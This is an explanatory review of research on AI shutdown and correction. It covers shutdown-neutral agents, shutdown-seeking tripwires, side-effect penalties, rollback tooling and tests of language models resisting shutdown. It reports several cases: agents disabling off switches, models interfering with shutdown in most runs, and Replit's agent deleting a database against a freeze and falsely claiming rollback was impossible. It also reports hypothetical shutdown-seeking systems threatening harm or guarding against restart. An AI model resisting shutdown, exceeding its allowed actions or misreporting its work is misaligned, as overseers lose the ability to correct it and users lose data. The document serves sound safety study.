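Thorstad objects that neutral systems can perform much worse than ordinary ones. Suppose a system can choose with certainty between a short run that yields 1 coin and a long run that yields 100. An ordinary system chooses the long run and gets 100 coins. A neutral system chooses at random and averages 50.5. It still has a perfect usefulness score, because it collects every coin available at whichever length it chooses. If there were ten possible lengths, with the longest yielding 100 coins and the others 1 each, it would average 10.9.

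Thorstad compares a neutral system's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. According to that argument, you shouldn't pay because you will be better off with the money whether or not the authorities jail you. This leaves out that paying makes jail less likely, just as the neutral system's reasoning leaves out that it can get a longer run.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because rewarding the total number of coins would teach the system to prefer long runs, which might lead it to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that a neutral system can still work well in real use, where it can't determine for certain how long it runs, because it makes good use of whatever time it gets and can invest for later.

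That defence doesn't cover cases where the system should try to get more time. Suppose the button in the coin example raises the chance of a long run from 1% to 99%, and pressing it costs a hundredth of a coin. A neutral system won't press it, so it averages about 2 coins instead of 99. This loss matters more for a system that has to keep itself running without supervision than for one whose running time is set by people, because a user who wants the 100 coins can grant the extra time.

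However, not every breakdown counts as shutdown. Thornley measures the length of a run by when the system receives the shutdown signal. If a car hit a rubbish-collecting robot, the robot could no longer work, but its run would not be shorter in this sense. A robot that is neutral about the length of its run would therefore still wait for a gap in the traffic.

Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax", and thinks developers should find out how likely systems are to resist shutdown before accepting it. Thornley argues for accepting it because POST would still work if the system had learned the wrong goals. He expects POST to be easier to train reliably than good goals, because it is simple and developers can reward it accurately. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether it is easier.

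### Gaps in human preferences

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon give a different argument for incomplete preferences, based on gaps in the human's own preferences. Developers often tune language models by showing a person two answers and asking which is better, without letting her say that she can't compare them. If she can't compare them, she may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then appear irrational to the system.

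This matters in the off-switch game, where a robot has less reason to defer to a person who makes mistakes. Suppose a person can't compare the answers in a fifth of the pairs she sees, and chooses between them at random. A robot that treated half of those choices as mistakes would estimate her error rate at 10%. In the earlier example with equal stakes, a robot that was 95% sure of its plan would defer to her only if her error rate was below 5%. Letting her say that she can't compare two answers would remove these apparent mistakes.

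Benavoli and colleagues propose a system that puts obeying a shutdown order strictly ahead of its task, instead of one that has no preference between run lengths. If obeying is worth 1,000 and finishing the task is worth 2,000, a system that adds up values will disobey when it can't do both. Their system first ranks its options by whether they follow the order and considers the task only to break ties, so no task can outweigh an order to stop. Values that differ by more than any finite factor, as these do, are called "non-Archimedean".

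The system also has to prefer stopping when the human tells it to stop and continuing when she doesn't. Benavoli and colleagues say this is hard to learn from data about people's preferences. Giving obedience to shutdown orders strict priority may also lead to the problem that Soares and colleagues found with requiring stoppable successors "at all costs", since even a tiny increase in the chance of obeying would outrank the whole task.

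## Making shutdown the system's own goal

The system that Benavoli and colleagues propose puts obeying a shutdown order ahead of its task. A more radical proposal makes shutdown itself the main goal, whether or not anyone orders it. Such a system would press any off switch it could reach and do no work, so designers put the switch out of reach. They can then give the system a reason to work by promising to switch it off once it has done enough. Or they can give it a second goal to pursue for as long as it can't shut down.

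Making shutdown the system's own goal abandons one of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set, that a system should have no incentive to cause its stop button to be pressed. Thorstad also drops this requirement, because he does not assume it would be bad for a system to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

### Death and the sign of the reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) presents a forerunner of this idea in its study of AIXI and related agents. AIXI can learn any environment that a computer could simulate, though no computer could run AIXI. The probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. The paper interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no further action. The agent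 counts rewards only while it is alive, so death is worth 0 to it even though nobody chose that value.

Suppose an agent can either earn a reward of 0.5 at each of ten steps or die immediately. Living is worth 5 and death is worth 0, so it avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −5 and death is still worth 0, so it chooses death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death if its rewards can't be negative, and seeks it if they are all negative.

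One tentative proposal is to use an agent with negative rewards as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops a system when it passes some limit. Designers normally have to specify the limit, and a clever system may find a way around it. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it could, so nobody would have to specify a limit. But its proposers warn that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

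### A button in a safe

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, try to meet that challenge by controlling the system's surroundings. In one of their examples, developers worry that a system will learn to hack. They give it the sole final goal of shutting down, lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer access in exchange for completed tasks. The system works for that access unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and shuts down instead of using the skill against people.

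Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is far easier to define than human flourishing. Designers could define it as using less computing power than some threshold, and reward the system in training whenever it presses a button. They also think the goal gives a system less reason to go to extremes, because a system that has shut down can't do anything more. By contrast, a system told to make at least 1,000 paperclips can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it may keep counting and making spares until it competes with people for resources.

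Proponents think a shutdown goal would be easier to train than utility indifference, which needs an exact balance between shutdown and the normal goal. However, the system might resist people who tried to remove its shutdown goal, because removing it would make shutdown less likely. People might then be unable to correct the system, even though they could stop it.

Training could also teach a slightly different goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that people tend to approve of progress as well as results, so a system may learn to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake. If it gets a reward of 1 for each step and 20 for shutting down, and can step back and start again, it gets more reward by staying on for another 21 steps than by shutting down. They describe a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*,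 where an agent trained on human preferences stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key because the learned reward gave it credit for being there.

### Conitzer's safety valve

Conitzer makes shutdown the system's primary goal and useful work its secondary one, and places the off switch between two barriers. The inner barrier is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the designers is enough to get past it. The outer barrier is as strong as they can make it. A system that can't pass the inner barrier does its useful work, while one that can finds a quick, harmless off switch and has no reason to try the outer barrier. For example, if the designers fear that the system will gain unrestricted access to the internet, they can make it shut down when it visits a particular web page.

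A system with the goal of shutting itself down does so when its ability reaches a set level, much as a boiler's safety valve opens at a set pressure. The system is therefore trying to set off the tripwire, whereas it may try to avoid detection by an ordinary one.

Conitzer lists four conditions under which developers would never create a dangerous system. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single score measures ability, and that systems can reach the off switch at 60 and become dangerous at 80.

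| Condition | In the example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every dangerous ability has an easier exit below it | The exit is at 60 and the danger at 80 | Designers overlook an ability, such as persuasion |
| Developers finish testing a system between the two levels before trying a stronger one | They test a system at 70 | Ability jumps from 55 to 85 |
| That system takes the exit immediately | It shuts down | Its training gave it a different goal |
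| Developers then stop building stronger systems | They build nothing above 70 | They move the exit and carry on |

If all four conditions hold, nobody builds a system at 80, because the developers have already stopped at 70. Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and uses them to show how hard it is to make the arrangement foolproof. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, all four would hold only 66% of the time.

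He also considers a more modest use of the shutdown goal, as an addition to other safety measures. Even if the designers overlook one dangerous ability, the system may first develop another that lets it shut itself down. But the goal could also make a system less safe, by giving it a reason to do harm if harm would get it switched off.

### Doing harm to be switched off

This is the failure that Soares and colleagues found when the reward for shutdown is too high, except that here the designers have set it high on purpose. Unlike the coffee robot, a system whose only goal is shutdown has no safe range of rewards. Halving the reward halves the expected utility of every way of getting shut down, so the system's choice stays the same. Designers can influence that choice only by changing how likely each way is to succeed and how quickly it works.

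For example, suppose shutdown is worth 1 to the system today and loses 1% of its value with each day of delay. The system can do 30 days of honest work, after which there is a 95% chance that people keep their promise to switch it off. Or it can threaten to wreck something valuable, which has a 90% chance of getting it switched off within a day.

EU(work) = 0.95 × 0.99³⁰ = 0.70

EU(threaten) = 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.89

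A system whose goal is to be shut down can threaten people to make them switch it off. People could deter most other systems from blackmail by being ready to switch them off, but that would not deter this one. It might also do the damage instead of just threatening it, if that made people act faster.

Goldstein and Robinson divide the objection in two. The system might be unsafe because it manipulates people, or useless because they keep switching it off. They reply that either result would show that the designers had built its surroundings badly, and that shutdown lets them fail safely and try again. In their example, a system that should produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones to get itself turned off. The designers could respond to misbehaviour in the next version with a "slow shutdown", which cuts its computing power until it is almost off and can do nothing to speed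 things up. If this adds 100 days to the wait:

EU(threaten) = 0.90 × 0.99¹⁰¹ = 0.33

Honest work is now the better choice. But if the task took 200 days, working would be worth only 0.13 and the system would make the threat. Longer tasks therefore need longer delays, and no delay would deter a system that didn't mind waiting.

The reply is convincing for disturbing pictures, which people can delete before they try again, but much weaker if the first failure is an attack on a power station. Goldstein and Robinson say a decisive objection would have to show that no suitable surroundings are possible. That is a fair standard for rejecting the idea altogether, but a developer who wants to run a capable system needs evidence that its particular surroundings will work.

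Conitzer would deal with manipulation by making it easier for a system to reach its off switch than to manipulate people. If the system can manipulate people but can't reach the switch, the barrier around the switch is too strong. This should help when causing harm takes unusual ability, but often it takes only access. The Replit agent that deleted a founder's database used access it already had. An agent whose goal was to be shut down would have had a reason to delete the database, since that could lead people to shut it down, and tests of its abilities might not have given any warning. Designers would therefore also have to limit what the system can damage.

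To keep manipulative systems away from users, Goldstein and Robinson suggest that developers build shutdown-seeking systems while testing their methods, then give other goals to the systems they release. But the released systems would lack the tripwire.

A shutdown-seeking system might also refuse to work. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a 2023 forum post that independently proposed the same idea, is named after a cartoon character whose ultimate goal is to stop existing. One commenter argued that a system that would rather not exist might adopt a policy of refusing to cooperate, reasoning that people would not have built it if they had expected it to refuse. A defender of the proposal replied that if the system shut itself down instead of doing the task, the tripwire would still have worked. Shutdown would then serve as a warning signal, but the system would not do the useful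 work. The post also mentions the moral concern that a system capable of experience might suffer from wanting not to exist.

### Leaving without damage

A system that reaches its off switch may still do harm before it shuts down. If its goal is only to press the button, it may find a way to do so without shutting down, and then gather resources to press it repeatedly. A system that aims only to be off could achieve that by destroying the world. Conitzer suggests combining the two goals, so that the system aims to shut itself down by pressing the button. Designers could also ask it to shut down quickly and gracefully, but they would have to define "gracefully". Work on systems that minimise side effects might help with that. If earlier training taught the system to finish everything it was asked to do, it might postpone shutdown until it had completed its secondary task.

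The system may also build other machines to make sure it stays off. Suppose its goal is to stay off permanently, and there is a 30% chance that people will restart it. A machine that guards against a restart takes ten days to build and lowers that chance to 5%. With the same 1% daily loss, shutting down now is worth 0.70 and building the machine first is worth 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.86, so the system builds the machine first. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* mentions an extreme version, in which the system destroys the world so that nobody can ever restart it.

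Goldstein and Robinson think a system that seeks only a temporary shutdown may be more likely to set up defences, because it has reason to protect itself while it is off. That seems right if it has another goal to return to, but only a system that seeks to stay off has a reason to prevent a restart. They also expect a shutdown-seeking system to be careful about the successors it builds, because they might learn the wrong goal, a risk human designers also face. That gives it a reason to make them reliable for its own purposes, but once it is off for good, harm they do to people doesn't affect its goal.

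Conitzer also worries that a system might delay its own shutdown to help similar systems shut down. Suppose two systems each have a 60% chance of shutting down alone. Help from the other raises that chance by 30 percentage points, and giving help lowers the helper's own chance by 10, whatever the other does. But if the two reason alike, each can expect the other to choose as it does, and if both help, each has an 80% chance instead of 60%. A system that follows evidential decision theory may therefore help. Conitzer suggests wording the goal as shutdown without help from other AI systems. He accepts that this concern may seem fanciful for current systems, but warns that people could easily misjudge how a more sophisticated one would think.

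### Restarting and hardening

Trying again after a safe failure is central to Goldstein and Robinson's defence, but it is also one of Conitzer's main worries. When a system shuts itself down, its operators lose the work they wanted from it. They may be tempted to make the exit a little harder to reach and switch the system back on. In the earlier example, suppose a system with a score of 62 uses the exit at 60, so the operators move the exit to 65. If they raise it by another 5 after each later shutdown, the fourth change puts the exit at 80, where systems become dangerous, and the safety margin is gone.

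Conitzer thinks a restart could make sense if the operators first studied what happened and learned something that made them comfortable continuing. Even then, he expects that a dangerous ability nobody anticipated would probably emerge eventually. Competition may also lead developers to keep strengthening the barrier to get more work out of their systems than their rivals do. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* recommends erring toward an exit that is too easy rather than too hard, but an easier exit causes more shutdowns, which increases the temptation to make it harder.

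### Depending on a system that wants to stop

The arrangement could also fail after working well for years. In Conitzer's scenario, a very powerful system at first can't find a way to shut itself down, and it does so much useful work that people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. Then one day it finds a way. If it had a 1% chance of doing so each month, it would have a 45% chance of shutting down within five years.

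Conitzer recommends exits that a system finds either right away or never, which would also reduce the time it wastes searching. Suppose shutdown is worth 1,000 and an hour of useful work is worth 1, so another hour of searching is worthwhile only if it has more than a 0.1% chance of success. Suppose also that the system starts out 50% sure it can find the exit at all. If being able to find it means a 90% chance of success each hour, the system gives up after three failed hours. If it means only a 1% chance, the system searches for about 219 hours before giving up.

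If a system shuts itself down, people might be able to replace it with an earlier, less capable one, provided the interruption doesn't do too much damage first. But a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, could have made it easier to find a way to shut down, and the earlier system might then use it too.

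## Undoing what the system has already done

A shutdown prevents a system's further actions but doesn't undo its earlier ones, whether people ordered the shutdown or the system sought it. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that in September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to change only a test copy. At that rate, about 466 files a second, a developer who stopped the agent ten seconds after the deletions began would have lost more than 4,000 files.

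Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, illustrated the difference with an AI whose task is to paint a car pink. The AI starts by building self-copying nanomachines to do the painting. A shutdown button turns off the AI but may leave the nanomachines working. An AI with an abort button would have designed the nanomachines so that all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves on command.

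The AI therefore has to prepare very thoroughly for an abort before anyone asks for one. Suppose a million nanomachines double in number every hour, and the abort command reaches 99.9% of them. The remaining thousand will be back to a million in about ten hours.

Physical work raises a different problem. Soares and colleagues asked in 2015 what a system should do if people tell it to stop when it has half-finished a building. If it took down everything it had put up, parts of it would have to keep running for hours or days after the order, which could look much like disobedience to anyone watching. If the building is nearly complete, finishing it might leave less of a mess than demolishing it, but would go against the order to stop. Soares and colleagues also warn that a system required to dispose of dangerous materials before it shuts down might do so in a way nobody intended.

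### Measuring how much has changed

To keep its lasting effects small, a system needs a way to measure them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, subtract a penalty from the utility u of the system's ordinary goal:

U = u − μR

R measures how different the world becomes because of the AI, and μ sets how heavily that difference counts. Task success, measured by u, has an upper limit but R does not, so no success at the task can outweigh an enormous impact. The system compares its effects with a baseline world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on.

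The hard part is defining R, because every action changes something forever, even if only the position of some atoms. One suggestion is to choose millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalise the AI for changing their probabilities. Taking over the world would change many of these probabilities. Making breakfast for an undecided voter might tip a close election, but the penalty would be small because the AI couldn't have predicted that effect.

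This penalty applies to any large change, including one that people could easily reverse. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise the loss of options instead:

total reward = task reward − β × penalty

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

Here R(x, s) is how easily the system can get from situation x to state s. It is 1 if the system is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and usually in between, falling as the number of steps needed grows. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

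In a room with two vases, each vase can be whole or broken, so there are four possible states. If we ignore how long actions take, a robot can reach all four while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase puts two of these states out of reach, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, so the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

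The task reward separates breakage the job requires from breakage it doesn't. If β is 10, breaking one vase subtracts 5, so the robot won't break it for a shortcut worth 1. But if an omelette is worth 50 and breaking the eggs also subtracts 5, the robot makes the omelette.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the system some extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

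penalty(a) = sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| over the extra goals

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(a) / sum of Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ(a) is the most reward the system could still expect from extra goal i after action a, and "nothing" means taking no action. Suppose the system could earn 4 on one extra goal and 6 on another if it did nothing, and a shortcut would reduce the 4 to 1, for a penalty of 3. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, the shortcut's reward falls by 0.67 × 3/10, or about 0.2. If the task is worth 1, a slightly longer route that leaves both values unchanged is better.

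The extra goals don't have to include what the designers really want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. They reason that a robot that breaks expensive factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers meant to give it. A robot that avoids such damage can still do what the designers want if they later correct its reward.

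### Baselines that reward the wrong thing

The choice of baseline can create new incentives to do harm. An obvious baseline is the world as it was when the system started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small grid of squares on which a simulated agent moves, with a sushi dish travelling along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it makes the starting state unreachable. With this baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty for irreversible change, although doing so got them to their goal no faster.

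Comparing the world with how it would be if the system had never acted solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this inaction baseline can reward a system for undoing its own good work. In another grid, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns 50 for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step and 18 steps remain. An agent that rescues the vase and then stands still gets 50 − 18 = 32. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks after two steps, it gets 50 − 2 = 48. Several versions of the agent put it back. By the same reasoning, a medical system would be penalized for each day that a patient it had saved stayed alive.

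Both research teams therefore favour a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised once for a change, when it makes it, and reversing the change doesn't cancel the penalty. The comparison also includes what would happen if the agent did nothing more, to catch delayed harm, such as when the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will later drop it.

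Even this baseline can leave some harm uncounted. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. If the system spills coffee in the car, the spill doesn't count as harm because a crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but designers would have to define such a default for every task.

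### Side effects and the off switch

Turner and colleagues tested several designs in five grids, one of which had an off switch. In that grid, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch, and it can't reach its goal in that time. The best result is therefore for the agent to accept shutdown and earn nothing.

A penalty that counts only losses doesn't discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. Suppose the agent could earn a total of 10 on its extra goals if it stayed on and 0 if it shut down. Doing nothing leads to shutdown, so disabling the switch raises the total from 0 to 10. Because this is a gain, there is no penalty. Turner and colleagues count changes in either direction, which makes the penalty 10.

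The comparison also has to cover enough future steps. If the agent does nothing now, it could still disable the switch at the next step, so comparing single steps shows almost no difference. For an extra goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, a single-step comparison gives a penalty of 1 instead of 250, with the discount for later rewards used in the experiments. In the table, "yes" means that the agent achieved the best outcome.

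| Design | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids a pedestrian | Leaves the off switch alone | Leaves a rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
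| Inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counts only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compares single steps | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The last four rows are variants of attainable utility, each with one feature changed. The agent with no penalty passed the vase and pallet tests, so the failures in those columns come from badly designed penalties.

Krakovna and colleagues ran their own versions of the off-switch test. Their agents with an inaction baseline also disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the penalty counted any change. But all their agents with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone, whereas Turner and colleagues' agent with that baseline disabled it. The result therefore depends on implementation details. It also didn't hold in another grid, where an interruption left the agent stuck in place instead of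 ending the run.

Such a penalty may also fail to protect a stop button in other settings. It works in this grid because the agent will shut down if it does nothing, but people more often press a stop button in response to something the system does. If they would leave an idle system running, disabling the button in advance may change little compared with doing nothing, so the penalty may be small.

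These were early results under favorable conditions. The planning agents had perfect models of their grids. For each test, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β and kept the one that performed best by the designers' true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. This shows that a suitable weight exists, but designers who don't know what side effects to expect would have trouble finding it. The exact version of relative reachability also compares every pair of states. A grid with 10,000 states has about 100 million such pairs, and an office network has far too many to list.

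*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments, because they need information about the world's state that an agent in an open-ended setting doesn't have. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. This makes the idea usable, but the penalty now measures the overseers' concern instead of directly measuring what the agent could still do.

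### Learning to put things back

A system can also learn to undo its own actions. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots with two policies, or rules for choosing actions. One attempts the task, and the other, the reset policy, tries to return everything to its starting position. Before the robot takes an action, the system estimates how well the reset policy could recover afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over.

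In the simplest case, the estimate is the probability of a successful reset. With a threshold of 0.4, the robot would not take an action that it had only a 0.3 chance of undoing. In a small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of human interventions needed by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm that pushed a puck eventually did as well as one with ordinary training, with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with ordinary training, and it ended up running better because it wasted less practice time at the bottom of the cliff.

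The reset policy learns only through experience what it can undo. Early in training, the robot has to go over the cliff, or do something similar, to learn that it can't climb back. That is harmless in a simulation but unacceptable for a system that controls a power station. The method also treats every failure to reset as equally bad, whether a robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass. A real robot would have to rely on noisy sensors to tell whether the reset had worked, so a change that the sensors missed would count as undone.

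### Checkpoints, transactions and compensation

Software agents have an advantage over robots in undoing their actions, because a computer can store an exact copy of an earlier state. But they don't reliably choose reversible actions on their own. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tested four language models on requests that called for a temporary change, such as making the small print on one map readable. In 43% of the applicable cases, the models changed a setting for the whole device instead of using a tool limited to the task. When asked to reduce on-screen motion for a two-hour editing session, they did so but made no plan to restore the original setting afterward.

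Engineers therefore build undo mechanisms into the systems around the agent. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A compensating action offsets a change the system can't erase, as a refund offsets a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning the system to a checkpoint and running compensating actions for whatever has already taken effect outside it.

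*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) takes a snapshot before an agent uses a tool and treats each use as a transaction. The snapshot has to cover the agent's running programs as well as its files, because, as *DeltaBox* (2026) points out, the two no longer match if a rollback restores only the files. Most of the existing methods *DeltaBox* compares restore one or the other.

Rolling back the agent's memory can cause a similar problem. If the rollback erases the record of a bill payment but the payment stands, the agent may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security study of five agent frameworks that produced such double payments, as well as unauthorised forwarding of mail. A compensating action, such as requesting a refund, can deal with the first payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that writes compensating actions while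 planning a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. This helps only if a compensating action exists and works, and a shop may refuse a refund.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The state must have been recorded in full, the agent or whoever it acts for must be able to write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change. They used these conditions to sort 536 tools available to agents into five classes. The lowest class, which covers tools that only read, has 333 tools, and the highest, which includes tools that send content to outsiders, has 115. Only 31 are in the class for actions that can be reversed exactly.

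Their system requests human approval before an agent takes an action in one of the top three classes. They tested it on 2,158 recorded runs, some of which contained attempts to hijack the agent. It would have requested approval in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while a simple rule that requests approval before every change would have done so in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have made 1,904 requests and the simple rule 1,895.

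All 11 extra catches came from treating web page visits as possible data leaks, so they provide little evidence about judging reversibility. The classes are also provisional. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the other 73 were higher.

In recovery tests where someone had edited a file after the agent changed it, restoring the original snapshot also erased that person's edits. A method that merged the versions kept both people's text when the edits were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a human to settle. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the starting state would have missed the lost row.

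An agent also needs to know what there is to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in which a remote service carried out a request but its confirmation got lost. For example, an agent renews a $1,200 subscription, sees an error and tries again, so the customer pays twice. The agents, which ran on two small language models, completed 84% of tasks when nothing went wrong. On the tasks they could do without the fault, they recovered from it only 47% of the time.

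| What the agent does after the error | Recovery rate | Trials with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tries again, up to three times | 43% | 53% |
| Labels each request so that the service can ignore repeats | 53% | 45% |
| Consults its own record of what it did | 44% | 52% |

The agent's own record was of little use because it listed the agent's requests, and the agent couldn't check whether the service had carried them out. Labels worked perfectly where the service recognised them, but only three of the twelve test tasks used such a service, and the overall advantage varied too much across tasks to be statistically reliable. Sah and colleagues found the same gap in commercial models between doing a task and recovering from a fault. An agent that tried to compensate instead of retrying would also need to know whether the original action had happened, since refunding a payment that never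 went through is a new mistake.

Few systems offer a way to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included a way to undo effects outside the agent.

### The Replit database

A working undo can also go unused if the AI system tells the user that it is impossible. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent ignored a freeze on changes and deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, who was testing it. The deletion wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduced, say that the agent told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

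Lemkin could have found the rollback option in Replit's documentation. The Stack quotes a passage saying that a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and covers "any database changes". Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. These accounts don't show that the agent was trying to keep the deletion from being undone. But a user who believed its answer would have given up on a rollback that worked. False reports of success have a similar effect, because a user who trusts one has no reason to ask for an undo.

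Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most, because it limits what a mistaken agent can reach. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes how to restore a live database to an earlier point in time, but one plan keeps only seven days of history, so users on that plan cannot use it to recover data deleted before then. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim from the agent instead of relying on it.

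Keeping backups where the agent can't reach them protects against both accidental and deliberate damage. Cross reports that on 4 November 2026, while renumbering pages, Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude recovered them only because the storage service Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

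A system that pursued a fixed result would have a reason to delete the backup too. If its finished work is worth 10 and there is a 0.2 chance that people will reverse it, deleting the backup raises its expected utility from 8 to 10. Relative reachability would penalise the deletion because it makes the earlier state unreachable. A backup that the system can't delete is safer, because its protection doesn't depend on setting the penalty correctly.

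### What cannot be undone

Restoring a backup can't undo some effects. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts sending an email, posting in public and making a cryptocurrency transaction as irreversible, because the software that took these actions can't restore the earlier state on its own. The recipient of a payment may agree to return it, but once someone has read a secret, deleting the message only keeps new readers from seeing it.

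Copies make an action harder to undo, because the people reversing it have to find every one. If a confidential file reaches 100 people, and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it completely when asked, the chance that no copy survives is only 37%. The sender also can't confirm that every copy is gone, because a hidden copy can't be told apart from a deleted one. Copies of the system itself are even harder to recall, since they may keep acting and make more copies.

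Nobody can reverse a death. People can pay compensation, like the £200 the parents receive for their son's death in "The Monkey's Paw", but it doesn't bring the person back. A system that treated every harm as something it could compensate for would therefore misjudge the most serious ones, and people would need to veto its action or stop it before such a harm occurred.

Undoing an action also depends on someone wanting the earlier state back, and the system may have changed what that person wants. Soares and colleagues describe a system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and to resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. A person it had drugged into contentment might never ask for a reversal.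 This can also happen without drugs, since most of the users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated expressed no regret.

One remedy would be to let someone else request the reversal, based on a record of what the person wanted before. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If a system helped someone give up gambling, a reversal based on her earlier wishes would lead her back to it. Whoever decides has to judge how the change came about, and asking her whether she is happy with it isn't enough.

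## How language models behave when told to stop

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. They first reported their results in 2025 and published them in 2026 as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, interfered with the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

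The models in those runs had no instruction to accept the shutdown. Explicitly telling them to allow it reduced interference to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the researchers added that it should shut down even if this disrupted its task. It fell to 2% only when they said that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

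Thorstad takes most of these results as evidence against widespread resistance, since Grok 4 was the only one of the thirteen models that still resisted much after a plain instruction. That describes the models fairly, but an operator may not think to give such an instruction in advance, and without it the most capable models were the least likely to stop.

### Survival, the task or the instructions

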